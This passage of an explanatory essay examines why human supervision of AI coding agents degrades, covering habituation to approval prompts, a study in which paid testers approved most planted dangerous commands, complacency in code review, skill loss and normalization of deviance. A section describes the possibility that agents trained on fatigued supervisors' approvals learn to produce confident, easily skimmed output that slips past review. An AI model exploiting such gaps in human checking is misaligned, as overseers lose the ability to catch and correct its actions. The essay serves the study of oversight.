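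At the end, the students rated how much each permission concerned them on a scale from 1 to 7. The risky ones averaged 6.03 and the safe ones 1.97. As a group, the students still thought the risky permissions were serious, although they had been accepting more and more of them. This looks much like vigilance drift, but the evidence is incomplete because the students rated their concern only once and the average includes students who never stopped refusing.

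Habituation can also spread to warnings a person has never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 600 people sorted pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs, and had to click "continue" on a notice about their score after each picture. A realistic security warning then appeared after either the first picture or the fifteenth. One warning, a request for the user's location, looked much like the score notice. About 25% of people clicked through it at the start, and about 46% did so after 14 notices. Warnings that looked quite different showed no such increase. To check whether people were just tired, the researchers showed some of them a picture of a duck, which they dismissed no faster after 14 notices than at the start. People may still have become quicker at dismissing the location request because they had learned where to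 click.

In a later article, Vance (2025) reports two field experiments and another brain-imaging study on this effect, and argues that it can happen even to people who can consciously tell the warning from the notification. If so, the new reminders in Ancker's clinics may have shown no early peak because they arrived in a format clinicians had already seen thousands of times. Approval prompts have the same weakness, since a request to delete a database can appear in the same box as a request to list files.

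### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic compared its classifier with human testers on approval prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because the vendor had changed only the displayed text.

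The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The classifier, run on the same commands, stopped 937 (89%), including 800 that a tester approved. It allowed 6 that the testers stopped, so both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

The testers would have added little as a second check. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. People might be more alert if they saw only the few doubtful cases, but the experiment did not test this.

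Anthropic also found that the share of dangerous commands the testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the commands planted late were not harder to recognize.

### How much of the failure was fatigue

Most testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session approved it too. If all 1,053 testers had stopped it at the same rate as this early group, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. Those 36 are about 4% of the 910 commands testers let through, so the decline during the session accounts for very little of the failure.

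Some of the early failures may still come from fatigue that predates the study, if the testers had already clicked through thousands of similar boxes. Dangerous commands were also rare, which may have made testers more likely to miss them, as the low-prevalence effect would predict. Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may have understood it but approved it anyway because the project wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose. A developer whose own files were at risk might check more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

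The fall from 17% to 5% may not mean that testers became less attentive. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who read least. Suppose that 60% of testers are careful and stop 25% of dangerous commands, while the other 40% are hasty and stop 5%. Early in the session, they would stop 17% overall. If only the hasty testers reached 50 prompts, the late figure would be 5%, even though nobody had become less attentive. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command, or how many testers had seen 50 prompts by then. A fairer comparison would be among testers who eventually passed 50 prompts, between those who saw the command early and those who saw it late.

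Even if individual testers did get worse, the published figures can't show how, because Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless prompts (their false-alarm rate). If they refused 3% of harmless prompts throughout, their sensitivity (d′) would have dropped from about 0.93 to 0.24. But if that rate fell from 3% to 0.5% over the session, d′ would have stayed at about 0.93 and only their threshold for refusing would have risen. They may also have stopped reading most prompts, which seems likely where they approved a clearly dangerous command.

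Anthropic had a reason to want this result, since it published the experiment to justify making the classifier the default. Simon Willison interviewed two Anthropic employees on stage a month earlier, and he recalls one of them saying that the main risks were already "far lower than the average human reviewer" and that evaluations would follow. The employee may have seen the data by then, but the company still decided what to compare and what to publish. In March it had conceded that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The 13.6% comes from paid testers clicking through a series of prompts, so it doesn't measure what a careful reviewer can do.

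Records from real use are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. But the figures suggest that people also approve harmful actions when their own systems are at stake.

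### Why users reject plans but approve prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. An approval rate alone doesn't show how well people check, and users can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, so the difference doesn't establish that people read plans but not prompts. The experiment gives reason to think that people check prompts badly, but nobody has tested how well they check plans by planting faults in them.

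Changes in the approval rate are just as ambiguous. Anthropic put it at 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have asked to do fewer things they didn't want.

The contrast makes it less likely that users are generally unwilling to refuse the agent, since they reject plans quite often (although people who ask for a plan first may be more careful than other users). Something about the request itself probably matters, and the most obvious difference between permission prompts and plans is how often they appear. A developer may see dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day but only a few plans, and so has less opportunity to get used to approving plans automatically.

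The scope of an approval request also affects how well the user can judge it. A user can compare a plan with what they wanted, but may be unable to judge a single command without knowing what comes next. For example, deleting a folder is sensible if the agent is about to rebuild it, but could otherwise be disastrous.

Prompts can also be hard to understand. Plans usually describe the work in ordinary language, while a prompt shows the command to be run, and the user has to work out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions go ahead without review, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (some cases involved both). One prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py",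 which looks routine but allows whatever the script contains. Public reports aren't a random sample of sessions, but they show that even an attentive reader can't tell from some prompts what the command will do.

Unclear wording is a less convincing explanation for the results of Anthropic's experiment, where the commands were clearly dangerous. The testers already had the information they needed, so rewriting the prompts would help only if it got people to read them.

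Asking users to approve a whole plan instead of each command has risks. Mitchell and colleagues point to experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. The agent may depart from the plan, or need a command that nobody foresaw when the user approved it, and carelessly approving a plan can let through far more than carelessly approving a command. A researcher could test whether users scrutinize plans more closely by describing the same harmful step in a plan for some users and in a single prompt for others, and showing both groups the same number of requests. Varying the number of requests separately would show how much of the difference comes from repetition.

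### What the testers would have accepted

The experiment is good evidence that people who approve a series of routine prompts can't be relied on to stop a dangerous one. That is a failure of vigilance, but it isn't evidence of vigilance drift, because each tester's result came from a single session and a night's sleep might have brought the late testers back to 17%. The app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues comes closer to showing drift, since the students' refusals declined over three weeks despite nights and weekends off.

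The result does not show what the testers valued, because Anthropic does not report asking them what they thought of the command. A tester would have clicked the same button after not reading the command, reading it and assuming that the test environment was safe, or seeing nothing wrong with it. Only in the third case would the tester have had a low standard, and that standard might have been just as low before the session started.

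The vendor could have used the rested-supervisor test to tell these people apart with little extra effort. It could have asked every tester about such a command before the session, among other questions to avoid revealing the experiment, and again the next day. The vendor would probably have found little value drift, since a single session of approving prompts seems unlikely to cause it.

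## Complacency, justified trust and loss of skill

A supervisor who checks an AI agent less after six months may have become careless, or may have learned that the agent needs less checking. Only the careless case is complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its actual risk warrants. The older evidence on complacency comes from simulated flying and from cars. In 2026 researchers published records of people supervising coding agents over several months, but none of them shows how many faults the supervisors missed.

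### Complacency needs a benchmark

The psychologist Neville Moray objected to calling people complacent just because they had missed a failure. An operator watching several instruments can't look at all of them at once, so even one who divides their attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something goes wrong. Moray argued that critics must first work out how much checking the system needs, given how often it fails and how much harm its failures do, and can fault operators only for checking less than that.

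By this measure, a developer who opens four in five of an agent's changes to a payment system may be complacent, even though opening one in five may be enough for changes to a help page.

Complacency also differs from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice when it is wrong. Suppose an agent blames a crash on the wrong file. A developer who never opens the error log, because the agent is usually right, is complacent if the risk warranted checking it. A developer who reads the log, sees that it points to another file and still goes along with the agent shows automation bias. Putting the log on the screen might help the first developer but would do little for the second. Researchers usually treated complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, proposed a single model that explains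 both through attention.

Much of what psychologists know about complacency goes back to experiments that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues ran in the early 1990s. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the participants then had to catch. They caught far fewer of these failures when the system's reliability was constant than when it varied. When they had only the gauges to watch, they did well. Parasuraman and Manzey therefore conclude that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention.

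Moray's objection applies to these experiments too, because participants who gave most of their attention to steering may have been dividing it sensibly. But a supervisor who writes their own code while an agent runs is in much the same position, and has little reason to check on an agent that has performed steadily for weeks.

### When a review pays

A simple rule can turn Moray's benchmark into a number. Reviewing an action pays, on average, when

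p × q × L > k

Here p is the probability that the action is harmful, q is the chance that the supervisor catches the harm, L is the loss if the action goes through, and k is the cost of the review.

If one action in 10,000 would cause a loss of $50,000, the average loss without review is $5 per action. If a review takes 30 seconds of a developer's time at $100 an hour, it costs $0.83. A supervisor who catches half of the harmful actions saves an average of $2.50 per review, three times its cost. One who catches 5% saves $0.25, which is less than the review costs. Reviews break even at a catch rate of about 17%, so the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, would have saved less than their reviews cost.

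The agent is equally dangerous whether the supervisor catches half of its harmful actions or 5%, but catching fewer makes skipping the review look more rational. Supervisors who have stopped reading properly can find that their reviews caught almost nothing and conclude that reviewing is a waste of time. That is true of the reviews they have been doing, but careful reviews would still be worthwhile. If the rule is to serve as a benchmark for complacency, q has to be the catch rate of an attentive reviewer. Otherwise, supervisors could use the poor results of their own inattention to justify skipping reviews.

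Sometimes even an attentive reviewer can justify skipping the check. Suppose a classifier has already stopped 89% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's did in the same experiment. The remaining loss averages $0.55 per action, so even a perfect reviewer would save less than the $0.83 the check costs. But if a harmful action would cost $5 million, the remaining loss is $55 per action, and a reviewer who catches only 5% of the remaining harmful actions still saves $2.75. This fits Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing high-stakes changes.

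The rule counts only the harm that a review prevents today. A developer who reads an agent's code also learns how the project works and stays in practice, which may make later reviews better. The rule also assumes that the person who spends time on a review bears the loss when something goes wrong. If a company rewards supervisors for the number of tasks they finish, each review takes time they could use to finish other tasks, while the company bears most of the loss.

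Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied this conflict of incentives and found that the pay required to keep people checking rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Part of the reason is that, under the rule, each caught fault costs k / (p × q). For a supervisor who catches half of the harmful actions, each catch costs about $1,660 if one action in 1,000 is harmful, and $16,600 if one in 10,000 is. Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organization may rationally rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

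People may also relax faster than a system improves. Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* illustrates this with a robotic car. If the car decides correctly 99% of the time, its driver has to grab the wheel every day and so stays alert. At 99.99%, the driver has to step in only one day in a hundred, so the car seems safe and watching it feels unrewarding. But the car will still crash on that day if the driver isn't ready.

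The same thing can happen with an agent. Suppose the agent makes 100 faults in 1,000 actions and its supervisor catches 84 of them, so 16 get through. An update halves the number of faults to 50, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only half of these, so 25 get through and the better agent leads to more harm. With a catch rate of 50%, the update would reduce the number of missed faults only if the agent made fewer than 32.

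### Four hundred reviewers of agents' code

The most detailed record of how people change as they check agents' work comes from GitHub, a site where developers share code. A coding agent can submit a pull request (a proposed change to a project), and a human reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 11,429 reviews written over about seven months in 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents.

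Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's reviews into an early and a late half, and also into ten equal steps of experience, from first to latest.

| Measure | Start | End | What the figures compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 30.1% | 36.8% | Early and late halves |
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenths |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenths |
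| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenths |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | First and last tenths |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Early and late halves |

Not everyone changed in the same direction. Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is "reflexive habituation under growing workload", meaning that reviewers inspect code less after many good experiences with it. That is closer to complacency than to habituation in the strict sense. The argument depends on five claims:

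1. The same people approve more of the agents' code as they gain experience.
2. The code has not improved enough to explain this.
3. The reviewers have not become more lenient toward all code.
4. They inspect the agents' code less.
5. They inspect it less than its risk warrants.

The evidence that approvals rose is strong overall but much weaker for individual agents. Approvals rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot, whose work 241 of the reviewers had checked at least five times. The changes for Devin (up 3.8 points), Codex (up 1.8) and Cursor (down 1.4) could all be due to chance.

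An approval rate also depends on how many rounds of review the code needs. GitHub lets a reviewer comment on a pull request several times before approving it. If the data include all these rounds, a rate of 30.1% means about 3.3 reviews per approval, and 36.8% means about 2.7. An agent that needed fewer corrections would raise the rate even if reviewers were as careful as before.

The largest gap is that Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, and the code may have improved because the agents received updates during the year. They point out that the median pull request did not get smaller, but size is a poor measure of quality. They also fitted a statistical model to each of 343 reviewers to see whether approvals rose with the number of reviews the person had done or with the date. Experience seemed to matter and the date hardly did. This is weak evidence, because experience and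 the date increase together, and half of the 400 reviewers had written no more than about 17 reviews, which is too few for a model to separate such closely linked causes.

Reviewers may also have helped their agents write better code. Dhanorkar and colleagues found in interviews that developers write standing instructions for their agents and learn which jobs to hand over. A reviewer who did this would see better pull requests from their own agents as they gained experience, regardless of the date. Approvals would then rise because the reviewer had become more skilled at using the agent, while checking its work no less carefully.

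To check whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of code that people had submitted to the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code in 30.7% of reviews and people's code in 37.8%. The rate for agents rose to 41.7% by July, while the rate for people fell to 29.1% by June. This makes general leniency unlikely. But it doesn't favor complacency over improvement in the agents' code, because either could have raised approvals for agents alone.

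The comparison has other limits. Only 728 people appear in both sets of reviews, and too few had reviewed enough of each kind in both periods for Yu and colleagues to follow the same individuals. The human rate for July, 22.2%, is based on only 207 reviews. Approvals of human code also fell, possibly because developers began to give agents the easy jobs and keep the hard ones. That shift would raise approvals for agents and lower them for people even if reviewers judged code the same way as before.

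The main evidence that reviewers inspected the code less is that they wrote fewer comments. People whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate stayed about the same wrote roughly as many as before. Yu and colleagues argue that someone who had merely come to trust the agent would approve more but inspect just as closely. But a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong may write no comments, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. And someone with good grounds for trust would sensibly inspect less, so even a drop in inspection would not show that reviewers had become complacent.

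The longer delays are hard to fit into the argument. We might expect someone who approves by reflex to do it quickly, but the median time to a review more than tripled. Yu and colleagues suggest that pull requests waited longer in the queue and that reviewers then spent less time reading them. That is possible, but the records include only the times when the agent submitted the code and the reviewer responded, not how long anyone spent reading. Delays and approvals were also almost unrelated, so there is little support for the idea that reviewers approved more because work had piled up.

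The study is therefore good evidence that people change how they review an agent's code within months, but only suggestive evidence that they become complacent. The share of bugs that reviewers caught may have fallen, risen or stayed the same. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. Counting the bugs that surfaced later in approved code would help settle this, especially if early and late reviewers had approved code of similar difficulty.

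### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Reviewers on GitHub see the work after the agent has finished. People who use an agent directly can also step in while it is running, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how this changes with experience. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had had around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the moment the agent starts until it stops.)

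Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, a rise in automatic approvals doesn't mean people have given up supervising.

The change of strategy could account for all the extra interruptions, even if no one became more watchful. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they let the agent run. If the share of turns in which they let it run rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%.

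People also interrupt agents for reasons that have little to do with safety. When Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, the most common was users supplying missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions users noticed or missed.

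The figures also compare different people. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after September 19, 2025, and it published the report five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Part of the change may also have occurred because Claude Code then asked for approval by default, and people took time to find the setting and turn it off.

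Some evidence suggests that more trust was justified. When Anthropic's own staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The company used its own model to judge success, and a task can succeed even if the agent did something dangerous along the way. Still, sensible supervisors would intervene less as an agent improved.

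### Why experience can mislead

Supervisors learn only of the errors that surface, and some, like the silent defects in Dissanayake's experiment, do not. If an agent makes ten faults in 1,000 actions and the supervisor's catch rate falls from 84% to 50%, the supervisor sees five faults instead of about eight. The agent appears to have improved by 40%, which can persuade the supervisor to check even less. Supervisors can't rely on their confidence to detect this decline, because confidence is a poor guide to performance.

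Even a supervisor who misses nothing will find it hard to learn how often rare harms occur. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, there is a 90% chance that none of 1,000 actions will be. If the agent is ten times as dangerous, the chance is still 37%. Someone who has watched 1,000 harmless actions therefore can't tell which kind of agent they have, though the difference greatly affects how much they should check. In the example with a $50,000 loss, a reviewer who catches only 5% of harmful actions saves $0.25 per review with the safer agent and $2.50 with the more dangerous one.

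The agent also changes with each version, so a supervisor's experience goes out of date. A new version may do better on most tasks and worse on a few, and a supervisor who has spent months learning where the old one tended to fail may now look in the wrong places. A decision to trust one version can also carry over to the next, because nobody has to reconsider existing permission rules when a new version arrives. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules allowed any command run through a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. Claude Code now suspends the broadest rules when its classifier is on, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

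Justified trust needs evidence that doesn't depend on what the supervisor happened to notice, such as test results or faults that other people found later. It also needs some assurance that this evidence still applies to the current version of the agent.

### Four weeks with partial automation

Cars offer a cleaner test than coding agents because researchers can follow the same drivers while the software stays the same. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo with two kinds of automation. Adaptive cruise control managed only speed and distance from the car in front, while Pilot Assist also kept the car in its lane. The driver remained responsible for the car at all times. Cameras recorded when drivers took both hands off the wheel or used a phone or other device.

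The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, ran the trial with MIT. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports little or no difference in disengagement at first between driving by hand and driving with either system. After a month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they had been at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually, according to lead researcher Ian Reagan, quoted in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020). With adaptive cruise control alone, the volunteers were no more disengaged than in manual driving, perhaps because they still had to steer.

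*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to 29 drivers in three groups. In two groups, drivers using Pilot Assist became more distracted or more likely to drive hands-free in the second two weeks. Drivers in the third group were often distracted or hands-free from the start and showed no such rise. They drove after two software updates, one of which made the automatic steering cut out less often. Their training had also stressed the benefits of the automation, while the other groups had heard more about its limits. The study can't show which of these differences mattered, or whether the drivers themselves differed from those in the other groups. A company that looked only for change over time would have missed the problem in this third group, even though it paid the least attention.

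The updates came between groups, so each driver in the trial had the same software for all four weeks, and better software can't explain why drivers relaxed. They may have learned more about what the car could do, but it still needed someone ready to take over. This makes complacency a more convincing explanation here than in the GitHub study. However, the trial measured hand position and distractions, not whether drivers missed hazards. Drivers in every group also had both hands off the wheel less than 1% of the time, counting manual and automated driving together. It is still an inference that people who supervise agents follow the same pattern, especially since supervisors, unlike drivers, don't usually risk their own lives.

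### Loss of skill

A supervisor can pay close attention and still miss a fault because they no longer know enough to recognize it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as one of the "ironies of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarize the argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on. The operator must then handle the rare and difficult cases they are least prepared for.

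In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help them spot growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients than before it was introduced. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so changes in the patients or the workload may have contributed. Using AI as an aid also differs from supervising an agent that does the work. Still, the study comes closer to testing for lost skill than a questionnaire would, because it measured what doctors found without help.

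Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that oversight degrades the overseer. In their account, people who delegate their work have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider other explanations and build up knowledge. They also lose track of the task's current state, which makes it hard to step in suddenly. Beginners may never acquire the skill that experienced supervisors risk losing, so a company with competent supervisors today could have nobody to replace them in ten years.

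Delegation may explain this loss of skill better than oversight does. A developer who delegates all their programming and approves the result unread gets no practice, but one who works through an agent's code line by line may learn a good deal from it. Researchers could test this by comparing developers who delegate equally often but differ in how carefully they review. If careful reviewers kept their skills, supervisors would need better review habits more than time away from agents.

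Loss of skill can also make reviews cost more than they save. In the example with a $50,000 loss, a supervisor whose catch rate drops from 50% to 25% still saves $1.25 per review, more than the $0.83 each review costs. If the supervisor also needs twice as long to understand what the agent is doing, each review costs $1.67, which is more than it saves. Extra attention can't fully make up for lost knowledge, and rest won't restore it.

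Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as a plan unfolds. This difference explains why agents are harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that people need the skills they may lose in order to judge an explanation, and that an explanation can be wrong or make people trust the agent too much.

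They also describe how weak supervision could change the agents themselves. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired or unskilled supervisors approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals could teach agents to produce more of it, even if no developer intended this. Supervisors would then have even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, and nobody has yet shown it in agents that people supervise. If it did occur, approval rates would rise from one version to the next, just as they would if the agents had become more reliable.

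## Normalization of deviance

Normalization of deviance is a group's gradual acceptance of departures from its own standard because no harm has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea to explain why NASA kept launching the space shuttle with a known fault until Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. It differs from complacency, in which supervisors check too little. NASA's engineers examined the damage when a shuttle returned and tried to fix the cause, but still came to regard it as acceptable.

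The evidence for normalization of deviance comes from the shuttle program and experiments on near misses. For AI agents, there are arguments by analogy and some figures on how many people let agents run without approval.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The fault was in the O-rings, rubber seals between the segments of the booster rockets that kept hot gas from escaping. The design did not allow for any erosion, but on some flights hot gas ate into the rings. In her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan breaks NASA's response into a cycle:

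1. Engineers found a sign of possible danger, such as an eroded ring.
2. NASA officially acknowledged it.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. NASA officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew.

When the space shuttle came back safely and engineers found more damage, they compared it with the damage they had accepted the last time, not with the original design. The limit on acceptable damage kept rising, although nobody decided to raise it far. The same could happen to a team that lets an agent change up to 100 lines of code without review. If the team raises the limit by 20% after every few uneventful months, ten increases bring it to about 619 lines, which the team might well have refused at the start.

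Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, describes in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* how officials treated damage as evidence of safety. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only after someone cut it one full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compares this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

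Feynman found that standards had slipped in a similar way for the shuttle's main engines, whose turbine blades were cracking. The FAA counted a cracked blade as a failure, but people at NASA came to argue that only a completely broken blade was one, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. A company could do the same with its agents if it stopped counting changes they made outside their project as incidents whenever someone managed to undo them.

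The danger was less obvious at the time than it seems now. Vaughan points out in *System Effects* that every mission brought anomalies in many parts of the shuttle. After a flight with erosion, the next might have little or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Damage beyond the accepted range seemed to come from circumstances too unusual to recur. When damage kept recurring, engineers took the pattern as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. A supervisor could reason in all these ways about an agent that sometimes edits files it shouldn't.

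NASA also had to keep to a launch schedule, partly because its yearly funding from Congress depended on it. It still stopped flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The four-level review before each launch did not correct the mistake, because the upper levels relied on analysis from the same project groups that had judged the rings safe. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way information moved through NASA, which kept the people at the top from seeing how serious the erosion was even though nobody hid it.

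### Following the rules

Vaughan initially looked for misconduct. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the commission's report had given her the impression of "amoral, calculating managers", but records in the National Archives showed that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and consistently followed it. People who use her term often leave out this part of her account. For example, *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (Banja, 2010) applies the term to medical staff who violate recognized standards of practice, sometimes for years.

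An organization that supervises agents needs to know whether people are breaking its rules or the rules themselves have loosened. If developers turn off approval prompts against company policy, enforcing the policy may solve the problem. If the company's own review board has approved each extension of what the agent may do, enforcement changes nothing, because everyone is already complying. More attentive supervisors wouldn't help either, because they would see that the company allows the agent's action.

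Normalization of deviance is harder to distinguish from the open revision of a bad rule. NASA's decisions probably looked like sensible revisions to the people making them, since each had an analysis behind it. In an open revision, though, someone compares the proposed rule with the original and gives a reason for the whole change, beyond the fact that nothing has gone wrong. If waivers expired, people would have to make that comparison.

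By the rested-supervisor test, NASA's engineers underwent value drift as a group, because most of them would have called a slightly eroded ring acceptable even if they were well rested and looking straight at it. They had come to believe that such rings were safe, so better reasoning might have changed their minds. Their judgment doesn't mean they cared less about astronauts' lives than before.

### What 24 safe flights could show

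The reasoning that reassured NASA can be set out in steps:

1. The shuttle has flown with eroded rings before.
2. None of those flights ended in disaster.
3. If eroded rings were dangerous, at least one of those flights would probably have ended in disaster.
4. The next flight will be like the earlier ones.
5. So it is safe to fly again.

The first two premises were true. Whether the third holds depends on the number of flights, and the rule of three is a quick way to test it. If each run has a probability p of causing harm, and the runs are independent, the chance of no harm in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. It falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n harmless runs one can say with 95% confidence only that the harm rate is below roughly 3/n.

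After 300 harmless runs, an agent's harm rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, the next 10,000 runs would include about 100 harmful events, which would cost $5 million in total if each cost $50,000. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 harmless runs.

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the Challenger disaster, which puts the upper limit on the risk of a loss at about 12% per flight. The limit for flights with eroded rings was higher, because only some of the 24 had them. Feynman reports that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance that all 24 flights would succeed. The record was therefore almost no help in choosing between two estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand.

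The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. A team that trusts an agent more after 300 harmless runs than after three is reasoning correctly, as long as it doesn't treat those runs as proof that a rare disaster won't happen. The team should also use whatever else it knows. For example, Feynman mentions a safety officer's count of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed. He also thought the erosion was a warning, yet officials cited the flights that survived it as evidence of safety.

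The fourth premise failed because of the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F. An agent's past runs can lose their relevance just as suddenly when its developer releases a new version or someone attacks it. Even the second premise is doubtful for agents, because a run that seemed harmless may have left an undetected defect.

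Feynman compared the inference to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan replies, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, that no one was playing Russian roulette, because analysis of the damage and the success of later missions had convinced people that it was safe to fly. Both can be right, because a person playing Russian roulette knows about the bullet, whereas NASA's engineers thought their analysis had ruled out the danger. But Feynman had also examined that analysis, which rested on a curve drawn through scattered data. Some points were at twice the predicted value, so the engineers should have known that erosion that deep was possible.

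### Near misses

Experiments can show that escaping harm makes people take more risks, which accident histories can't. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which chance helped to avert a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and the ratings of both differed significantly from those of the manager who failed. In further studies, people with information about near misses chose a riskier option than people without it.

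This could be rational if a near miss were good evidence that the danger is small. Dillon and Tinsley considered that explanation and concluded that people felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. If supervisors react the same way, surveying them about how often their agent fails might not reveal the change, which would appear only in what they let the agent do.

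The effect seems to depend on how people interpret the near miss. According to *interpreting near misses*, from AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, researchers call a near miss "resilient" when people credit their own precautions and "vulnerable" when they credit luck. People can interpret the same event either way, and most find near misses reassuring. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin in which people who saw near misses as disasters that did not occur underestimated later dangers and made riskier decisions.

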